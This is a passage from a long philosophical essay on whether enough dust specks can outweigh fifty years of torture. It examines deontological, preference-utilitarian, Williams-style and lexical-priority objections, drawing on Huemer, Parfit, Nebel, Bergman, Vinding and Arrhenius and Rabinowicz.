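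The American philosopher Michael Huemer shows how someone can add up well-being without thinking that only well-being matters. His *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) is about population size, and he qualifies each of his principles with the words "with respect to utility". This sets aside justice, freedom, knowledge and virtue, which he assumes are the same in all the worlds he compares. With that restriction, he suggests that one world is better than another whenever it contains more total well-being.

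A pluralist can accept this and still think that a world with more well-being may be worse overall because it is less just or less free. But to use those other values against the outweighing claim, she would have to show that one of them is at stake in the dust-speck case and that it outweighs any number of specks.

### Worse outcomes and forbidden acts

Deontologists reject consequentialism. They think some kinds of act, such as torturing an innocent person, can be wrong even if they have the best results. So they can agree with a consequentialist about which outcome is worse and still disagree about what anyone may do, as Norcross points out about death and headaches.

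Suppose an official learns that specks will land in 3^^^3 eyes unless she tortures an innocent man for fifty years. A deontologist will tell her not to do it, but this doesn't reveal which outcome he thinks is worse. He might also tell her not to torture one man to stop someone else from torturing five, even though he doesn't think that one torture is worse than five.

It is fairer to ask which of two harms to prevent. Philippa Foot, a British critic of utilitarianism, described a pair of rescues that separates the two questions. In one, a rescuer can save either five drowning people or one person drowning elsewhere. In the other, she can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road. In both cases, one person dies if she saves the five. Someone who would save the five in the first case but refuse in the second objects to killing and does not dispute that five deaths are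 worse than one.

An early reader of Yudkowsky's case proposed a similar test for the specks. Somebody is about to trip and suffer torturous pain, while on a planet with an enormous population, the wind is about to blow dust into everyone's eyes. You can prevent only one of the two. There is no torturer, so a rule against torturing people doesn't apply. A deontologist replied that this leaves out the central feature of the original problem, which is that torture involves a torturer. He was right that this matters to what one may do, and perhaps also to how bad the event is. But someone who objects only to the torturer hasn't given a reason to deny that enough specks are worse than fifty years of the same pain from natural causes.

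Even the choice between preventing the fall and preventing the dust isn't a perfect test of which outcome is worse. As Kelleher argued, one may be required to help the person with the most to lose even if helping the others would lead to the better outcome. A better test removes the choice. Suppose you learn that either the fall or the dust storm happened yesterday on a distant planet. You can still ask which would be worse news. A deontologist may well hope that it was the dust storm, but his theory about forbidden acts doesn't require him to.

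### Whether deontologists can do without aggregation

Many deontologists would object that it is a mistake to compare the outcomes at all. They think consequentialists ignore the separateness of persons by treating one person's loss and another's gain as if both fell within a single life. In *Two Dogmas of Deontology* (2008), Norcross divides this complaint into two objections, one to aggregation in ranking outcomes and the other to aggregation in deciding what people may do. He thinks the first is untenable.

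The American philosopher John Taurek argued that there is no moral reason to prefer the death of one person to the deaths of five. Norcross calls this thesis radical and notes that Taurek would say the same about five million. Most deontologists think that people have a duty to help others as well as not to harm them. If they want numbers to affect how people carry out the duty to help, they need to explain why five million deaths call for more effort than one.

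Non-utilitarians could say that numbers matter only when the harms are about equally serious. An argument by the British philosopher Derek Parfit challenges this. *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) quotes him considering the claim that we should give one person another year of life rather than give any number of other people another minute. Repeating that choice can leave everyone worse off. Suppose there are 1,000,001 people, and for each of them in turn we can give either that person a year or everyone else a minute. Always choosing the year gives each person one year, while always choosing the minutes gives each person a million minutes, or about 1.9 years.

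The same argument applies to the specks. Imagine 3^^^3 people, each facing fifty years of torture. For each of them in turn, we can either prevent the torture or spare everybody else a speck. If we always prevent the torture, every person ends up with almost 3^^^3 specks. Their lives would have to be unimaginably long to contain them all, and nearly all of that time could be spent blinking. Anyone who would rather endure the fifty years must agree that always preventing the torture makes everyone worse off. Someone who shares Rachels's view that no amount of mild pain in one life is as bad as agony would not agree.

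*Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* treats this result as proof that refusing to aggregate is indefensible, which is too strong. When the choice comes up only once, the person who loses a year gets nothing in return, and a deontologist could think this matters. She would then have to accept that the right choice depends on whether many similar choices are going to follow, which is awkward but not obviously absurd.

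*Separate people have independent value* reverses the original complaint by arguing that a view fully respects the separateness of persons only if it holds that torturing five people to death is five times as bad as torturing one, other things being equal. On this view, the first victim's suffering doesn't make the second victim's matter any less. That seems right about five tortures, but it is less clear that we can work out from the separateness of persons how many dust specks are as bad as one torture.

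Deontologists have at least two replies to Norcross. The more modest comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson, whom he quotes in a footnote. She thinks that producing enough good can sometimes justify infringing a person's rights, but not if the good consists of tiny benefits to a great many people. In her words, "where claims are concerned, the numbers do not count". A claim here is a right that one person holds against another. Someone who accepts this can agree that the specks are the worse outcome and still say that preventing them, however many there are, could not justify torturing anybody.

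Foot's reply goes further. According to Norcross, she thought it makes no sense to say that one state of affairs is better overall than another from the point of view of morality. Huemer attributes a similar position to Thomson, who held that things are always good in some particular way, such as for a certain person or purpose. Huemer answers that he seems to understand perfectly well what it means to ask whether one world would be better than another. He has considered whether he is misusing the word "better" and doesn't think he is.

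That won't persuade anyone who finds the question empty. But people who agree with Foot can't say that the torture is worse overall than the specks, either. They can say that we should help the torture victim, and that torturing people is wrong. If they are right, it isn't true that the specks outweigh the torture, but it also isn't true that the torture is worse overall, which is the judgment that makes most people want to reject the outweighing claim.

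Norcross also addresses aggregation in deciding what people may do. He argues that objections to it rely on distinctions, such as the one between killing and letting die, that almost all consequentialists consider morally unimportant. This may reassure consequentialists, but it gives a deontologist no reason to abandon the distinctions. And if those distinctions explain why we mustn't torture one person to prevent the specks, the torture could be wrong even if it isn't the worse outcome.

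### Non-utilitarians who say yes

Some people separated the outweighing claim from utilitarianism in early discussions of Yudkowsky's case. His follow-up, *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, was partly an answer to Paul Gowder, who had said that both utilitarianism and choosing specks over torture depend on intuition. A commenter who was not a utilitarian defended choosing torture with a version of the spectrum argument, and thought its assumptions hard to deny consistently. The discussion also included the remark, "Utilitarianism is false, but Eliezer was still right about torture and dust specks."

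Bentham's Bulldog mentioned three philosophers without utilitarian sympathies: Huemer, Dustin Crummett and Philip Swenson. He didn't quote Crummett or Swenson or describe their reasons, so his report is only second-hand evidence of their views. Huemer's own writings are more informative.

In *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*, Huemer favours moderate deontology, but only as the "least bad" theory. When the economist Bryan Caplan asked why he wasn't more enthusiastic, he replied that many deontological intuitions lead to paradoxes. Suppose that one action would harm Ann but benefit Bob by a greater amount, and another would harm Bob but benefit Ann by a greater amount. A deontologist thinks that each action is wrong on its own, yet doing both would leave both people better off. Caplan suggested that the solution might lie in consent, but Huemer pointed out that Ann might agree only to the action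 that benefits her. *The biggest problem with deontology* reports that he calls this sort of difficulty the Aggregation Problem, though it involves aggregating actions rather than harms to different people. Huemer hasn't given up deontology, and he wrote in *Knowledge, Reality, and Value Book Club* that he still accepts that it is wrong to harm one person without their consent in order to benefit someone else.

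He also thinks that small harms can add up to more than a great one. *In Defence of Repugnance* treats the belief that no amount of headache relief is worth a human life as an extreme example of a common mistake, failing to see how much a small value can amount to when it is repeated many times. He borrows an example from Norcross. If one death is worse than any number of headaches, it is presumably worse than any amount of inconvenience too, and we should greatly lower speed limits to save a few lives, which hardly anyone wants to do. Huemer thinks few people would want to live in a society that made every change that would save a life at the cost of some convenience or entertainment.

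The example differs from the specks case because drivers share the risk of dying as well as the convenience of arriving sooner. Huemer's discussion is also about death and headaches, and he doesn't mention Yudkowsky's case there. But he suggests that more total well-being is always better with respect to utility, which implies that enough specks are worse than a torture if only well-being is at stake. He also rejects lexical priority. Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) is the source of the argument from small risks that Bentham's Bulldog uses.

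Huemer directs that argument partly at absolutists such as the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics*, a shorter version of Huemer's paper, exempts weak deontologists, who think large enough benefits can justify violating someone's rights.

But weak deontologists who accept the outweighing claim have a different problem. If preventing specks does good that grows without limit as their number increases, then at some number it seems to do enough good to justify torturing someone. These deontologists can therefore forbid the torture only up to some number of specks, unless they adopt something like Thomson's restriction. If they do adopt it, they have to explain why tiny benefits add up when we compare outcomes but not when producing them would violate someone's rights.

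## Whether complex preferences give a reason to reject the conclusion

Neo, the reader who preferred happy dogs to pleasure-generating cells, appealed to a personal preference rather than a theory, unlike Huemer and the other non-utilitarians who accept the outweighing claim. Neo didn't think utilitarian mathematics could justify wanting more dogs, and added, "I just want it." Neo "similarly" despised the idea of torturing one person to spare many others a much slighter pain.

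*Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks* replies that none of the five arguments assumed utilitarianism. That is true, but it doesn't address Neo's own reason, which isn't obvious. Neo may mean that pleasure isn't the only thing worth having, or that people care about what happens to others as well as about the dust in their own eyes. Or Neo may simply prefer the specks and think that no argument can show a preference to be wrong. The complaint about denying one's identity suggests that Neo also thinks anyone who accepted the conclusion would betray something they live by.

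### Caring about more than pleasure

Yudkowsky, like many people, shares Neo's dislike of the pleasure cells. About three weeks after publishing the dust-speck case, he wrote *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), which describes a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who had predicted that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would replace the real thing because they would be much more fun. Yudkowsky agreed that they might be, but said he would make sure never to take them. He wanted somebody to make a real discovery as well as enjoy it, and he didn't want to become a pleasure centre in a vat. He listed art, science, love, lust, freedom and friendship among the things he values, and said that none of his basic values reduces to anything else.

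LessWrong's *Complexity of value* defines the idea as the thesis that a few simple rules can't sum up what people value. A related thesis is that losing even one of these values could be disastrous. If we kept them all except our liking for novelty, the future might be full of people replaying a single optimal experience for ever.

Yudkowsky more or less agrees with Neo about the dogs, and he still chooses the torture. In *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, from January 2008, he repeated that music means more than the happiness it produces, and said he was open to its value being more complicated than he knew. But he thought this sort of complication belonged to the value of a single event, and he wanted to avoid it when multiplying by the number of people affected ("When lives are at stake, I shut up and multiply").

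This is consistent. A person who picks the dogs over the pleasure cells rejects hedonism, but the outweighing claim compares pains with other pains. Someone who loves dogs for their own sake will probably still think it worse for a thousand dogs to have painful sores than for one dog to have sores that hurt very slightly more. The spectrum argument starts from judgments of that kind.

*Complexity of value has implications for Torture vs Specks*, a post, tried to use the complexity of human values to argue against Yudkowsky's answer. Its author objected that the thought experiment puts all human experience on a single scale from pain to pleasure. It is easy to see that fifty years of torture is worse than five, the author said, because it is more of the same thing. But torture and specks are very different, and the author argued that comparing them requires a full understanding of human values,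 which nobody has.

Commenters replied that this misunderstood the idea. A person can care about freedom, happiness, love, beauty and fun and still combine them into one ranking, for instance by scoring each and then adding the scores or using the lowest one. One commenter said that a complicated formula doesn't change the answer about the specks.

Complex preferences give no reason to reject the conclusion if each speck takes the same small amount off the happiness score. Suppose happiness starts at 8, the other four scores are 5, and the torture takes 10 off happiness. The total falls from 28 to 18 and the lowest score from 5 to −2. Enough specks would take 11 off happiness, leaving a total of 17 and a lowest score of −3, so the specks are worse by either formula. If the torture also reduced freedom and love, it would only take more specks to outweigh it. But if all the specks together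 could never take more than 1 off happiness, the torture would be worse by either formula. The answer therefore depends on how discomfort adds up across people, regardless of how many other things are on the list.

The post's author later admitted that it had needed more thought, and claimed only that we should be less confident in this kind of reasoning because we understand our values so poorly. That is fair, but it gives us reason to doubt both answers. The author's remark about five and fifty years also supports those who accept the conclusion, since the spectrum argument never requires a direct comparison of torture with a speck.

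A better argument from complex values is that fifty years of torture deprive the victim of friendships, freedom and the chance to make or discover anything, while a speck deprives nobody of these. Perhaps discomfort can never add up to losses of that kind. But many people would feel just as sure of their answer if the torture lasted an hour and the victim then recovered completely and lost no friends, so their conviction that no number of specks is as bad seems to be about agony itself. Anyone who does rest the objection on friendship has to explain why people who value their friends highly will miss a friend's dinner because of a headache.

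### Preferences about other people's torture

The 3^^^3 people in Yudkowsky's example might have preferences about the choice itself. A reader called Skeptasmic wrote that he would accept a speck in his own eye to prevent any chance of somebody else being tortured, and that just about anyone would. He thought that the number of people makes no difference, and that if all of them would choose the dust, it makes no sense to choose the torture on their behalf.

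Preference utilitarians, who measure how well things go by how far people's preferences are satisfied, can put this more exactly. Suppose that each of n people has a preference of strength s against getting a speck. A fraction p of them also object to the torture, each with strength a, and the victim's own preference against it has strength T. The specks frustrate preferences with a total strength of ns, and the torture frustrates preferences with a total strength of

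T + pna

The torture is therefore worse whenever pa is at least as large as s, however large n is, because as the number of specks grows, so does the number of people who object to the torture. If one person in a thousand objects, the objection need only be a thousand times as strong as the wish to avoid a speck. A utilitarian of this kind could apparently choose the specks without giving up addition.

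One reply is that nobody in the example knows about the choice. When a commenter raised the torture's wider consequences, Yudkowsky specified that it had no lasting consequences larger than a moderately sized galaxy. If 3^^^3 people had heard about the torture, their distress would far exceed that limit.

This rules out distress but not necessarily frustrated preferences. Many people who prefer that their spouse be faithful think an affair would be bad for them even if they never found out. Similarly, someone could have a general preference that nobody be tortured, and the torture would frustrate it even if they never learned of it. To exclude this too, the example has to stipulate that such preferences don't count or that the people don't have them.

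Whether preferences about how other people's lives go should count is a long-standing dispute. Some welfare economists would leave them out, because including them means counting some people's interests several times, so that a popular person's headache would matter more than a hermit's. Such preferences can also be vicious. The university notes *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams’ “Against Utilitarianism”* mention Williams's case of a majority that would punish an innocent minority. If most of the 3^^^3 people mildly enjoyed the thought of someone being tortured, the formula above would favour the torture even if there were no specks.

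But leaving all these preferences out also causes a problem. Williams, who wrote the case against utilitarianism in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), pointed out that many human projects involve other people's interests. A theory that left them out would count little besides selfish desires and a general wish to maximise everyone's satisfaction. Somebody who spends years campaigning against torture seems to lose something when it continues.

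The argument has a problem even if the preferences do count. When n is 3^^^3, the victim's own preference, T, makes hardly any difference to the total, so almost the whole case against the torture comes from the onlookers' disapproval. That can't be what people mean when they say that the specks are nothing compared with what the victim would suffer. Suppose the specks land only in the eyes of newborn babies, who have no views about torture. If there are enough babies, the preference-utilitarian sum favours the torture again, but people who were appalled by the claim that the specks outweigh the torture will be no less appalled.

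Skeptasmic's version avoids the formula and relies on what each person would accept. But each person is comparing the torture with one speck, and everybody agrees that the torture is worse than one speck. A generous person might give up a finger to save a stranger's life. If a million people each gave up a finger to save the same stranger, it would be reasonable to think that together they had given up too much, even though each was willing.

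Bentham's Bulldog made a different reply, about full information. If people knew that an elderly couple with oozing sores were sleeping together, they might want the couple to stop, but this gives the couple no reason to. He thinks we should ask what people would want if learning the facts did them neither harm nor good. He expects they would then choose the torture, because he thinks the specks are worse. That last step won't persuade anyone who disagrees with him about the specks. But it shows that asking what informed people would want may just be another way of asking which outcome is worse.

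If all the people really did volunteer, letting the dust fall wouldn't wrong them. Their consent may well settle what to do, but it doesn't determine how bad 3^^^3 specks are.

### Wanting an outcome and thinking it better

Perhaps Neo just prefers the specks, without relying on any of these arguments. In *Defending One-Dimensional Ethics*, Holden Karnofsky imagines a dialogue in which a non-utilitarian version of himself takes a similar position, calling ethics a complex set of intuitions with no master system. His utilitarian version replies that many of these intuitions are about pleasing our peers or suiting ourselves, and proposes an "other-centered" ethics, based as far as possible on what other people need and want rather than on the chooser's own preferences and goals.

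His test for this is a "win-win" principle. If everyone affected by a choice is at least as well off in World B as in World A, and someone is better off, one should choose World B. He says that anyone who still prefers World A, whatever moral rule they cite, is making the choice about themselves and not about helping others. The non-utilitarian later objects that the utilitarian would spend a fortune on giving strangers nice days at the beach instead of fighting injustice and extreme suffering. The utilitarian replies that spreading money over causes that feel worthy satisfies the giver's own moral urges. Karnofsky recommends the utilitarian approach for some decisions, such as giving to charity, and says he is conflicted about how far to take it.

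The distinction between wanting an outcome and thinking it better is sound. A father may want his own daughter to escape a broken arm, even if two children he has never met will break theirs instead, without thinking that one broken arm is worse than two. Neo's "I just want it" is likewise a good reason to want more dogs, but it isn't evidence about which world is better for those who live in it.

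It fits the torture case less well. Someone who prefers the specks is usually thinking of the victim, so the preference is already other-centred. The win-win principle cannot decide between the two options by itself, because the victim is much better off with the specks and everyone else is slightly better off with the torture. Karnofsky's utilitarian reaches his conclusion only by adding comparisons between small benefits and tiny risks of disaster. Without these, an other-centred person could choose either option.

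Neo might also reject the distinction. Anti-realists about morality think there are no moral facts independent of what people care about. They can agree that torture is terrible for its victim and that a speck is a nuisance to whoever gets it, but they deny that any further fact determines how to weigh the two. If only our attitudes can settle that, it seems strange to tell Neo to set a deeply held one aside.

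Yudkowsky accepts part of this. He says that moral arguments can only start from intuitions, and that without any we could not reason about morality at all. But he adds that we also have intuitions about how to resolve conflicts between intuitions and how to turn them into general principles. He thinks that people who keep every particular judgment and refuse to build on these more general intuitions will end up with circular preferences.

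Yudkowsky's view that two separate harms are exactly twice as bad as one is also something he cares about, and Neo may not share it, so none of this settles the matter in Yudkowsky's favour. The spectrum argument depends instead on attitudes that Neo very likely has. Neo presumably cares more about keeping a hundred people out of scalding water than about keeping one person out of water a hundredth of a degree hotter, and feels the same about the next hundredth. These preferences are as much a part of Neo's identity as the revulsion at torturing someone to prevent specks, so appealing to identity can't show which Neo should give up.

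An anti-realist can reject one of the steps, and no moral fact makes this a mistake. Neo would then have to accept vastly more victims in exchange for imperceptibly cooler water. A person could sincerely have that preference, but few people who say they prefer the specks have considered whether they do.

### Williams on integrity

Neo's complaint about denying one's identity resembles Williams's best-known objection to utilitarianism, which Williams presents through two examples. Jim can shoot one person or watch a soldier called Pedro shoot twenty. George can take a job developing chemical and biological weapons or leave it to a rival who would take the research in more dangerous directions.

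A utilitarian treats his own projects as one set of satisfactions among all those he can affect, and drops them if the total is higher without them. Williams thinks this is reasonable with many projects. But people also have what he calls commitments, for example to a person or a cause, and may build their lives around them. He finds it absurd to expect someone to step aside from such a commitment just because other people's projects have changed the total. The agent would no longer be acting from his own convictions, but only carrying out whatever decision was best given everybody's projects. Williams calls this demand "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity". His objection isn't that giving up the commitment would be painful, since a utilitarian could include that pain in the total.

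The objection is about how people should decide what to do. Williams doesn't suggest that twenty deaths are no worse than one, and he thinks the utilitarian answer is wrong for George but probably right for Jim. A lifelong campaigner against torture could refuse on Williams's grounds to torture anyone, however many specks this would prevent. She could still agree that the specks are the worse outcome, since that judgment doesn't require her to abandon any project.

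Williams's argument may still bear on judgments about outcomes. In a passage quoted in the university notes, he says that utilitarianism alienates people from their moral feelings as well as from their actions. Anyone who accepts that enough dust specks outweigh the torture may seem obliged to treat their horror at the torture as a mistake.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* suggests otherwise. A ship's officer beats drowning people away from a dangerously overcrowded lifeboat, and the memory torments him. He saved as many lives as possible, but it would be wrong to tell him that his anguish is irrational. Someone can likewise judge that the specks are worse and still be horrified by the torture. The horror is appropriate because the torture victim suffers far more than anyone who gets a speck.

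Williams also recommended trying to understand one's reactions before discounting them or adding them to a total. Neo's revulsion might be a reaction to what a torturer does, or pity for the victim. It conflicts with the outweighing claim only if it includes the judgment that no number of specks could be as bad as the torture. That judgment might be central to who Neo is, but that wouldn't make it true, since people have built their lives around false beliefs.

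### Preferences that would exclude the claim

A person's preferences could rule out the outweighing claim only if they were about how pains compare. A commenter on *Complexity of value has implications for Torture vs Specks* suggested representing values by ordered lists of numbers instead of single numbers. If the first number stands for agonies and the second for mild discomforts, one torture is (1, 0) and the specks are (0, 3^^^3). Someone who gives the first number lexical priority, using the second only to break ties, will think the torture worse however many specks there are. A bound on the total badness of specks would have the same effect if it were lower than the badness of the torture.

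Incomparability would rule out the claim in a weaker way. In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky mentioned the possibility that different kinds of happiness belong on different scales with no way to convert between them, and he treated this as a separate question from whether happiness is all that matters. If agony and discomfort were like that, neither the specks nor the torture would be worse than the other. Neo, who despises the idea of choosing the torture, presumably thinks the torture is worse.

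Someone can have any of these preferences without having a complex set of them. A hedonist who cared only about pleasure and pain could give agony priority over discomfort, set a limit on how bad all the discomfort in the world can be, or refuse to compare the two.

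## Whether utilitarians can reject the conclusion

Hedonists may be free to rank pains in any of these ways, but utilitarians also have to add them up, which seems to force them to accept that enough specks are worse than the torture. If each speck is bad to some fixed degree, however small, the total badness of the specks must eventually exceed that of the torture.

Bentham's Bulldog disagrees that utilitarians must accept the outweighing claim, though he accepts it himself. He doesn't defend his bracketed remark that they can reject it, but elsewhere in *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks* he discusses the work of Aaron Bergman, who has given an argument that would support that remark.

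### The missing premise

Bergman argues that the five parts of utilitarianism don't imply that enough happiness could make up for, or "offset", any suffering, though many utilitarians think they do. His reason is that summation, one of the five, requires adding up people's welfare but doesn't specify what sort of thing is being added. To get the usual result, one must also assume that all welfare lies on a single line of ordinary numbers, where a day at the beach might be 15 and a paper cut −2. He calls this a hidden sixth premise and thinks it is probably false.

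He accepts that the number of people and the length of an experience behave like ordinary numbers, so that fifty people enjoying a massage is 25 per cent better than forty. But he doubts that intensity works the same way, and in particular that a torture must be some definite number of times as bad as a pinprick.

The argument that enough specks must add up to more than the torture needs the same premise. It relies on the Archimedean property: for any two positive quantities, enough copies of the smaller add up to more than the larger. Positive real numbers have this property, and so do quantities of milk. Derek Parfit observed that a vast heap of bottles holding one drop each could contain more milk than a few full ones. But according to Nebel's *Totalism Without Repugnance*, well-being is different because it has many dimensions, and the assumption that they all reduce to one number is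 controversial.

Bergman also makes the bolder claim that some suffering really can't be offset. He imagines a perfectly rational and selfish being who will live everyone's life, and asks whether it would accept seventy years of the worst conceivable torture in return for any amount of happiness afterwards. Bergman would refuse, and he thinks the ideal being would too. He offers this as evidence and admits it isn't a proof.

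Classical negative utilitarians, who aim only to minimize total suffering, think that no amount of happiness makes up for a torture, or even for a dust speck. They can still say that enough specks contain more suffering than the torture does, and so outweigh it.

The bolder claim does rule out the outweighing claim, though, for anyone who thinks that happiness can make up for specks. Suppose that enough happiness would offset n specks, but that no amount would offset the torture. The specks together with that happiness are at least as good as nothing happening, while the torture together with the same happiness is worse than nothing happening. So the torture with the happiness is worse than the specks with the happiness. Since the happiness is the same in both cases, we can leave it out and conclude that the torture is worse than the specks, whatever n is.

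### Adding up pairs of numbers

A utilitarian who rejects the single scale needs some other way to add. The simplest is to use ordered pairs like those that one commenter suggested for complex values. In each pair, (E, M), E is the total amount of extreme suffering and M is the total amount of mild suffering. A torture contributes (1, 0) and a speck contributes (0, 1), so two tortures and five specks come to

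2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0, 1) = (2, 5)

Extreme suffering has lexical priority, so M matters only when two outcomes have the same E.

The theory keeps all five parts of utilitarianism. Only well-being affects the value of an outcome, and that value is a sum. Exchanging one victim for another leaves the sum unchanged, so everybody counts equally. Any two pairs can be ranked, so a limited number of options always includes at least one best option, and an agent can be required to choose a best one. Each speck adds (0, 1) however many there are already, so sparing five people a speck is five times as good as sparing one, as *Types of Utilitarianism* says it should be.

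This way of adding harms lacks only the Archimedean property, that enough instances of a smaller harm outweigh a larger one. The specks add up to (0, n), and no value of n makes that worse than the torture, which is (1, 0). So summation alone doesn't imply the textbook's further claim that enough mild headaches must outweigh a death.

Giving torture lexical priority also differs from calling it infinitely bad. If one torture were infinitely bad, two would be no worse, since doubling infinity doesn't make it larger. If harms are instead scored as pairs, with torture counted first, two tortures come to (2, 0), which is worse than (1, 0) for one.

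Nebel argues that this view is still utilitarian, because we can add pairs just as we add single numbers, and more well-being is always better. He also notes that people often read John Stuart Mill as a utilitarian who ranked the pleasures of the intellect above any amount of merely sensory pleasure, and it would be odd to define utilitarianism in a way that excludes Mill. But Nebel admits that his approach doesn't help hedonists who deny that any pleasure or pain has priority over another. If a torture and a speck differ only in how much pain they contain, the milk comparison is right.

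John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences among gambles meet four conditions, we can represent them by ordinary numbers. Bentham's Bulldog once raised this theorem with Bergman as an objection to using more than one scale. One of the conditions, continuity, requires that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be nothing happening, B a speck and C the torture. Continuity then implies that some small chance of the torture is exactly as bad as a speck that is sure to happen. Anyone who gives torture lexical priority denies this. Denying it causes serious trouble with tiny risks, but utilitarians can do so because continuity isn't among the five parts of utilitarianism.

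### Where the chain has to break

A utilitarian can therefore reject the outweighing claim without contradiction. She still has to answer the spectrum argument, and the pairs cover only the two ends of the spectrum. Pains must stop counting towards E and count only towards M at some point between torture and specks.

In *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, an essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Vinding (2020) distinguishes two ways one harm can outrank another. A harm is *strongly inferior* to another if a single case of the first is worse than any number of cases of the second. It is *weakly inferior* if some number of cases of the first is worse than any number of cases of the second. Anyone who thinks the torture is worse than any number of specks thinks torture is strongly inferior to a speck.

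*On Millian Discontinuities* pointed out that this doesn't mean that some harm in the sequence from torture to specks is strongly inferior to the next. In Vinding's example, someone thinks that three seconds of torment are worse than any number of stubbed toes, but that one second of torment isn't.

A weak break, however, is unavoidable. If one torture is worse than any number of specks, then in any finite chain of harms from torture to a speck, at least one harm is weakly inferior to the next. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove the equivalent result for goods in *Millian Superiorities*, and the same proof works for harms.

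1. Torture is not weakly inferior to the second harm, so some number of cases of the second harm is at least as bad as one torture.
2. The second harm is not weakly inferior to the third, so some number of cases of the third is at least as bad as all those cases of the second. By Transitivity, it is also at least as bad as the torture.
3. Repeating this step down the chain gives a number of specks that is at least as bad as the torture, which contradicts the first supposition.

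So at least one harm in the chain must be weakly inferior to its neighbour. The proof needs only Transitivity and completeness, the assumption that of any two outcomes, one is at least as bad as the other. It doesn't require adding up harms. In effect, it is the spectrum argument in reverse, since a weak break is a place where Replacement fails.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz couldn't agree on what to make of their result, and left readers to choose between two options. One is to conclude that a series of small changes never leads to anything radically worse, which casts doubt on whether anything radically outranks anything else. The other is to keep the idea that small changes can add up to a radical difference, and accept that a harm can be weakly inferior to its neighbour in the series even when it is only slightly worse.

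The second option isn't open to a utilitarian who accepts separability, the principle that how two options compare does not depend on people whom the choice leaves unaffected. The option sounds fairly easy to accept. A utilitarian who took it could say that a million slightly milder tortures outweigh one torture, and that only some enormous number of the more severe tortures is worse than any number of the milder ones.

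Nebel explains why, using an argument he credits to Karsten Klint Jensen. Suppose a million of the slightly milder tortures are at least as bad as one of the original kind, and two people are suffering the original kind. Replacing the first victim with a million people suffering the milder kind leaves things at least as bad, because the second victim is unaffected. Replacing the second victim in the same way does too, so two million milder tortures are at least as bad as the original two. We could do this for any number of victims, so no number of the original tortures is worse than every number of milder ones. If separability holds, then, there can be a weak break only where there is also a strong one.

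This makes the outweighing claim much harder to reject for a utilitarian who adds up pains. She has to say that somewhere in the chain, one person's pain is worse than very slightly milder pains suffered by a googolplex people. This is no more contradictory than any other lexical ranking, but very few people would believe it about two particular pains unless they were trying to avoid a conclusion about specks.

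Nebel finds strong inferiority too extreme and gives up completeness to avoid it. In his version, a difference in the more important number outweighs every possible difference in the other only if it exceeds some threshold. If we could either spare a prisoner a few hours of agony or cure an enormous number of minor headaches, it might be that neither option is better, and either could be permissible. But if we could spare the prisoner a year of agony, Nebel thinks it would be wrong to cure the headaches instead, however many there were. Fifty years of torture would presumably be well over the threshold.

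Giving up completeness makes the break easier to accept, but doesn't remove it. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove a second result without assuming completeness. Together with separability, it implies that for some neighbouring pains in the chain, no number of the milder ones is worse than one of the more severe. The milder pains might be incomparable with the severe one rather than better, but it is still strange that a googolplex of them wouldn't be worse. *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views* adds that avoiding a sharp break in this way requires worryingly radical incompleteness.

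### Whether unbearable pain marks the place

The break would be easier to accept if it came at a point that mattered, such as the one Raph proposed, where pain becomes unbearable. Vinding (2020), in *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, draws this line where the sufferer can no longer consent to the suffering. Vinding complains that spectrum arguments make any threshold look silly by describing it in terms of temperature. How the experience feels is what matters, and that doesn't closely track temperature. Touching something at 200 degrees for a split second may not hurt at all, but touching an iron rod at 100 degrees for a long time would be terrible.

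That complaint about the hot-water example is fair, but the proof works equally well for a chain of experiences in which each feels very slightly milder than the one before. The break still comes between two experiences that feel nearly the same.

Vinding also suggests that there may be no sharp line between bearable and unbearable suffering. It would be a fallacy to infer from this that no suffering is really unbearable, just as it would be to infer that nobody is really bald. That seems right, but nothing important depends on whether we call a particular man bald, so we can leave that boundary vague or put it wherever we like. By contrast, if unbearable suffering has lexical priority, then wherever we put its boundary, one person's suffering just above it will outrank that of a googolplex people just below it. Vagueness may explain why nobody can find the boundary, but it doesn't reduce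 this difference in priority.

A defender could say instead that every step of the spectrum argument is almost completely true, and that the small shortfalls build up until the conclusion is false. This is a respectable way of handling the paradox of baldness. Applied to pain, it means that somewhere in the chain it must be slightly false that a googolplex people suffering a barely milder agony is worse than one person suffering the original. That claim doesn't seem even slightly false.

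Making the threshold depend on the sufferer's state of mind has odd results too. Suppose a hardened soldier can barely endure a certain pain, while a nervous clerk can't quite endure it. The clerk's pain would then matter more than the same pain in any number of soldiers. Vinding could answer that the clerk's whole experience is worse than a soldier's because it includes more panic. It probably is, but it would have to be worse than any number of soldiers' experiences combined.

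Bergman admits that where he puts his threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and suggests it might fall at cluster headaches. He thinks the arbitrariness matters less if the amount of happiness needed to offset a pain rises towards infinity as the pain approaches the threshold. Suppose the threshold is at intensity 5, and offsetting a pain of intensity s takes s/(5 − s) happy lives. A pain of intensity 4 then takes 4 happy lives, one of 4.9 takes 49, and one of 4.999 takes 4,999, while no number is enough for a pain of 5. Bergman would say that the radical part of the view comes before the threshold, where the numbers are already enormous, and that the last step to infinity is comparatively small.

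This removes the sudden jump in how much happiness is needed to offset one pain, but a strong break remains when we compare pains with each other. If enough happiness can offset any number of pains of intensity 4.999, but no amount can offset one pain of intensity 5, then by the same reasoning that applied to specks, one pain at 5 is worse than any number at 4.999.

*Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* turns this into an objection with the case of a mugger who threatens to inflict extreme suffering on one person unless you inflict slightly less extreme suffering on a million others. If only the person's extreme suffering has priority, you should agree, and you should keep agreeing however many more victims the mugger demands.

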